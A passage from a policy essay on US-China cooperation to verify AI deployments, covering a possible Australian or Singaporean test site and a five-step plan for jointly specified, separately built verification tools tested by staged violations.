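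Dong also complains that American safety standards serve as industrial policy, protecting American companies and keeping others out. A tool designed by an American vendor alone would invite the same complaint, however well it worked. Joint design would not remove the politics, as Dong admits, but Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss requirements their own engineers helped write.

A third country could host the work. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues for Australia, which has no leading AI company to favour and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban and has 160 data centres, where the government could support voluntary trials of power meters and other equipment.

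The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. Australia's new AI Safety Institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years and no explicit mandate for verification. It also has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, which a Chinese official might see as another tie to the American side. Australia would therefore be more acceptable as the owner of a test site, where both sides bring their own equipment, than as the judge of who is cheating. Singapore could also own such a site.

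### A first joint project in five steps

These proposals are easier to combine than they look. The first three steps below require the two countries to exchange documents and test results, which would fit into the technical dialogue that MacCarthy and Schonander want. Only the last two require them to work in the same building. If relations broke down after the third step, each side would still have a working tool, and both tools would follow the same specification.

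**The first step is to choose one narrow claim.** A good candidate is "every answer that left this rack during these 30 days came from the model with this hash". The teams should use one American and one Chinese model whose weights are already public, so that neither side has a model to protect. The claim does not cover secret training, but a machine can check it exactly, and the teams can agree in advance on what would violate it. The project is in trouble if negotiators keep adding to the claim, or if the two sides cannot agree on whether an invented example violates it.

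**2. The two sides should publish a specification** that fixes the details their machines have to share, such as the hashing and the arithmetic. Lawyers on both sides can then clear a single public document instead of every conversation between engineers. The teams could test the specification by asking a university group in another country to build a working version from the document alone. If the group can't, the two sides are relying on understandings they haven't written down, which will cause disputes later.

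**3. The two sides should build separate versions.** If each side's program misjudges one record in 1,000 and the errors are unrelated, both will misjudge the same record only once in a million. But separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. If a tenth of the errors are shared, both programs will misjudge the same record once in 10,000. Early disagreements are useful because they expose unclear passages in the specification. If two new programs never disagree, the teams have probably shared code.

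**4. Running both versions at a shared site.** A rack in a third country's working data centre would expose the equipment to failing chips, software updates and tired staff. Each side would install its own machines, and the host would hold the third key for approving updates. The teams should use chips that both can legally buy, even if they are slow, because the claim doesn't depend on speed. Long waits for visas or export licences are the warning sign. If they hold up one side's engineers for months, the other side will end up running the site alone, and the results will convince nobody at home.

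**5. Publishing failures.** Each team should attack the other's equipment and stage violations without warning. If the tools catch 60 out of 60 staged violations, the teams can be 95% confident that the tools would miss fewer than about 5% of violations of the same kinds. Before the first test, the two sides and the host should agree to announce every failure promptly and release the details once it is fixed. They should also agree that the host will publish the complete test logs if each side reports only the other's failures. A year without any failures would suggest weak attacks or suppressed results, since even the carefully built nuclear prototypes had faults.
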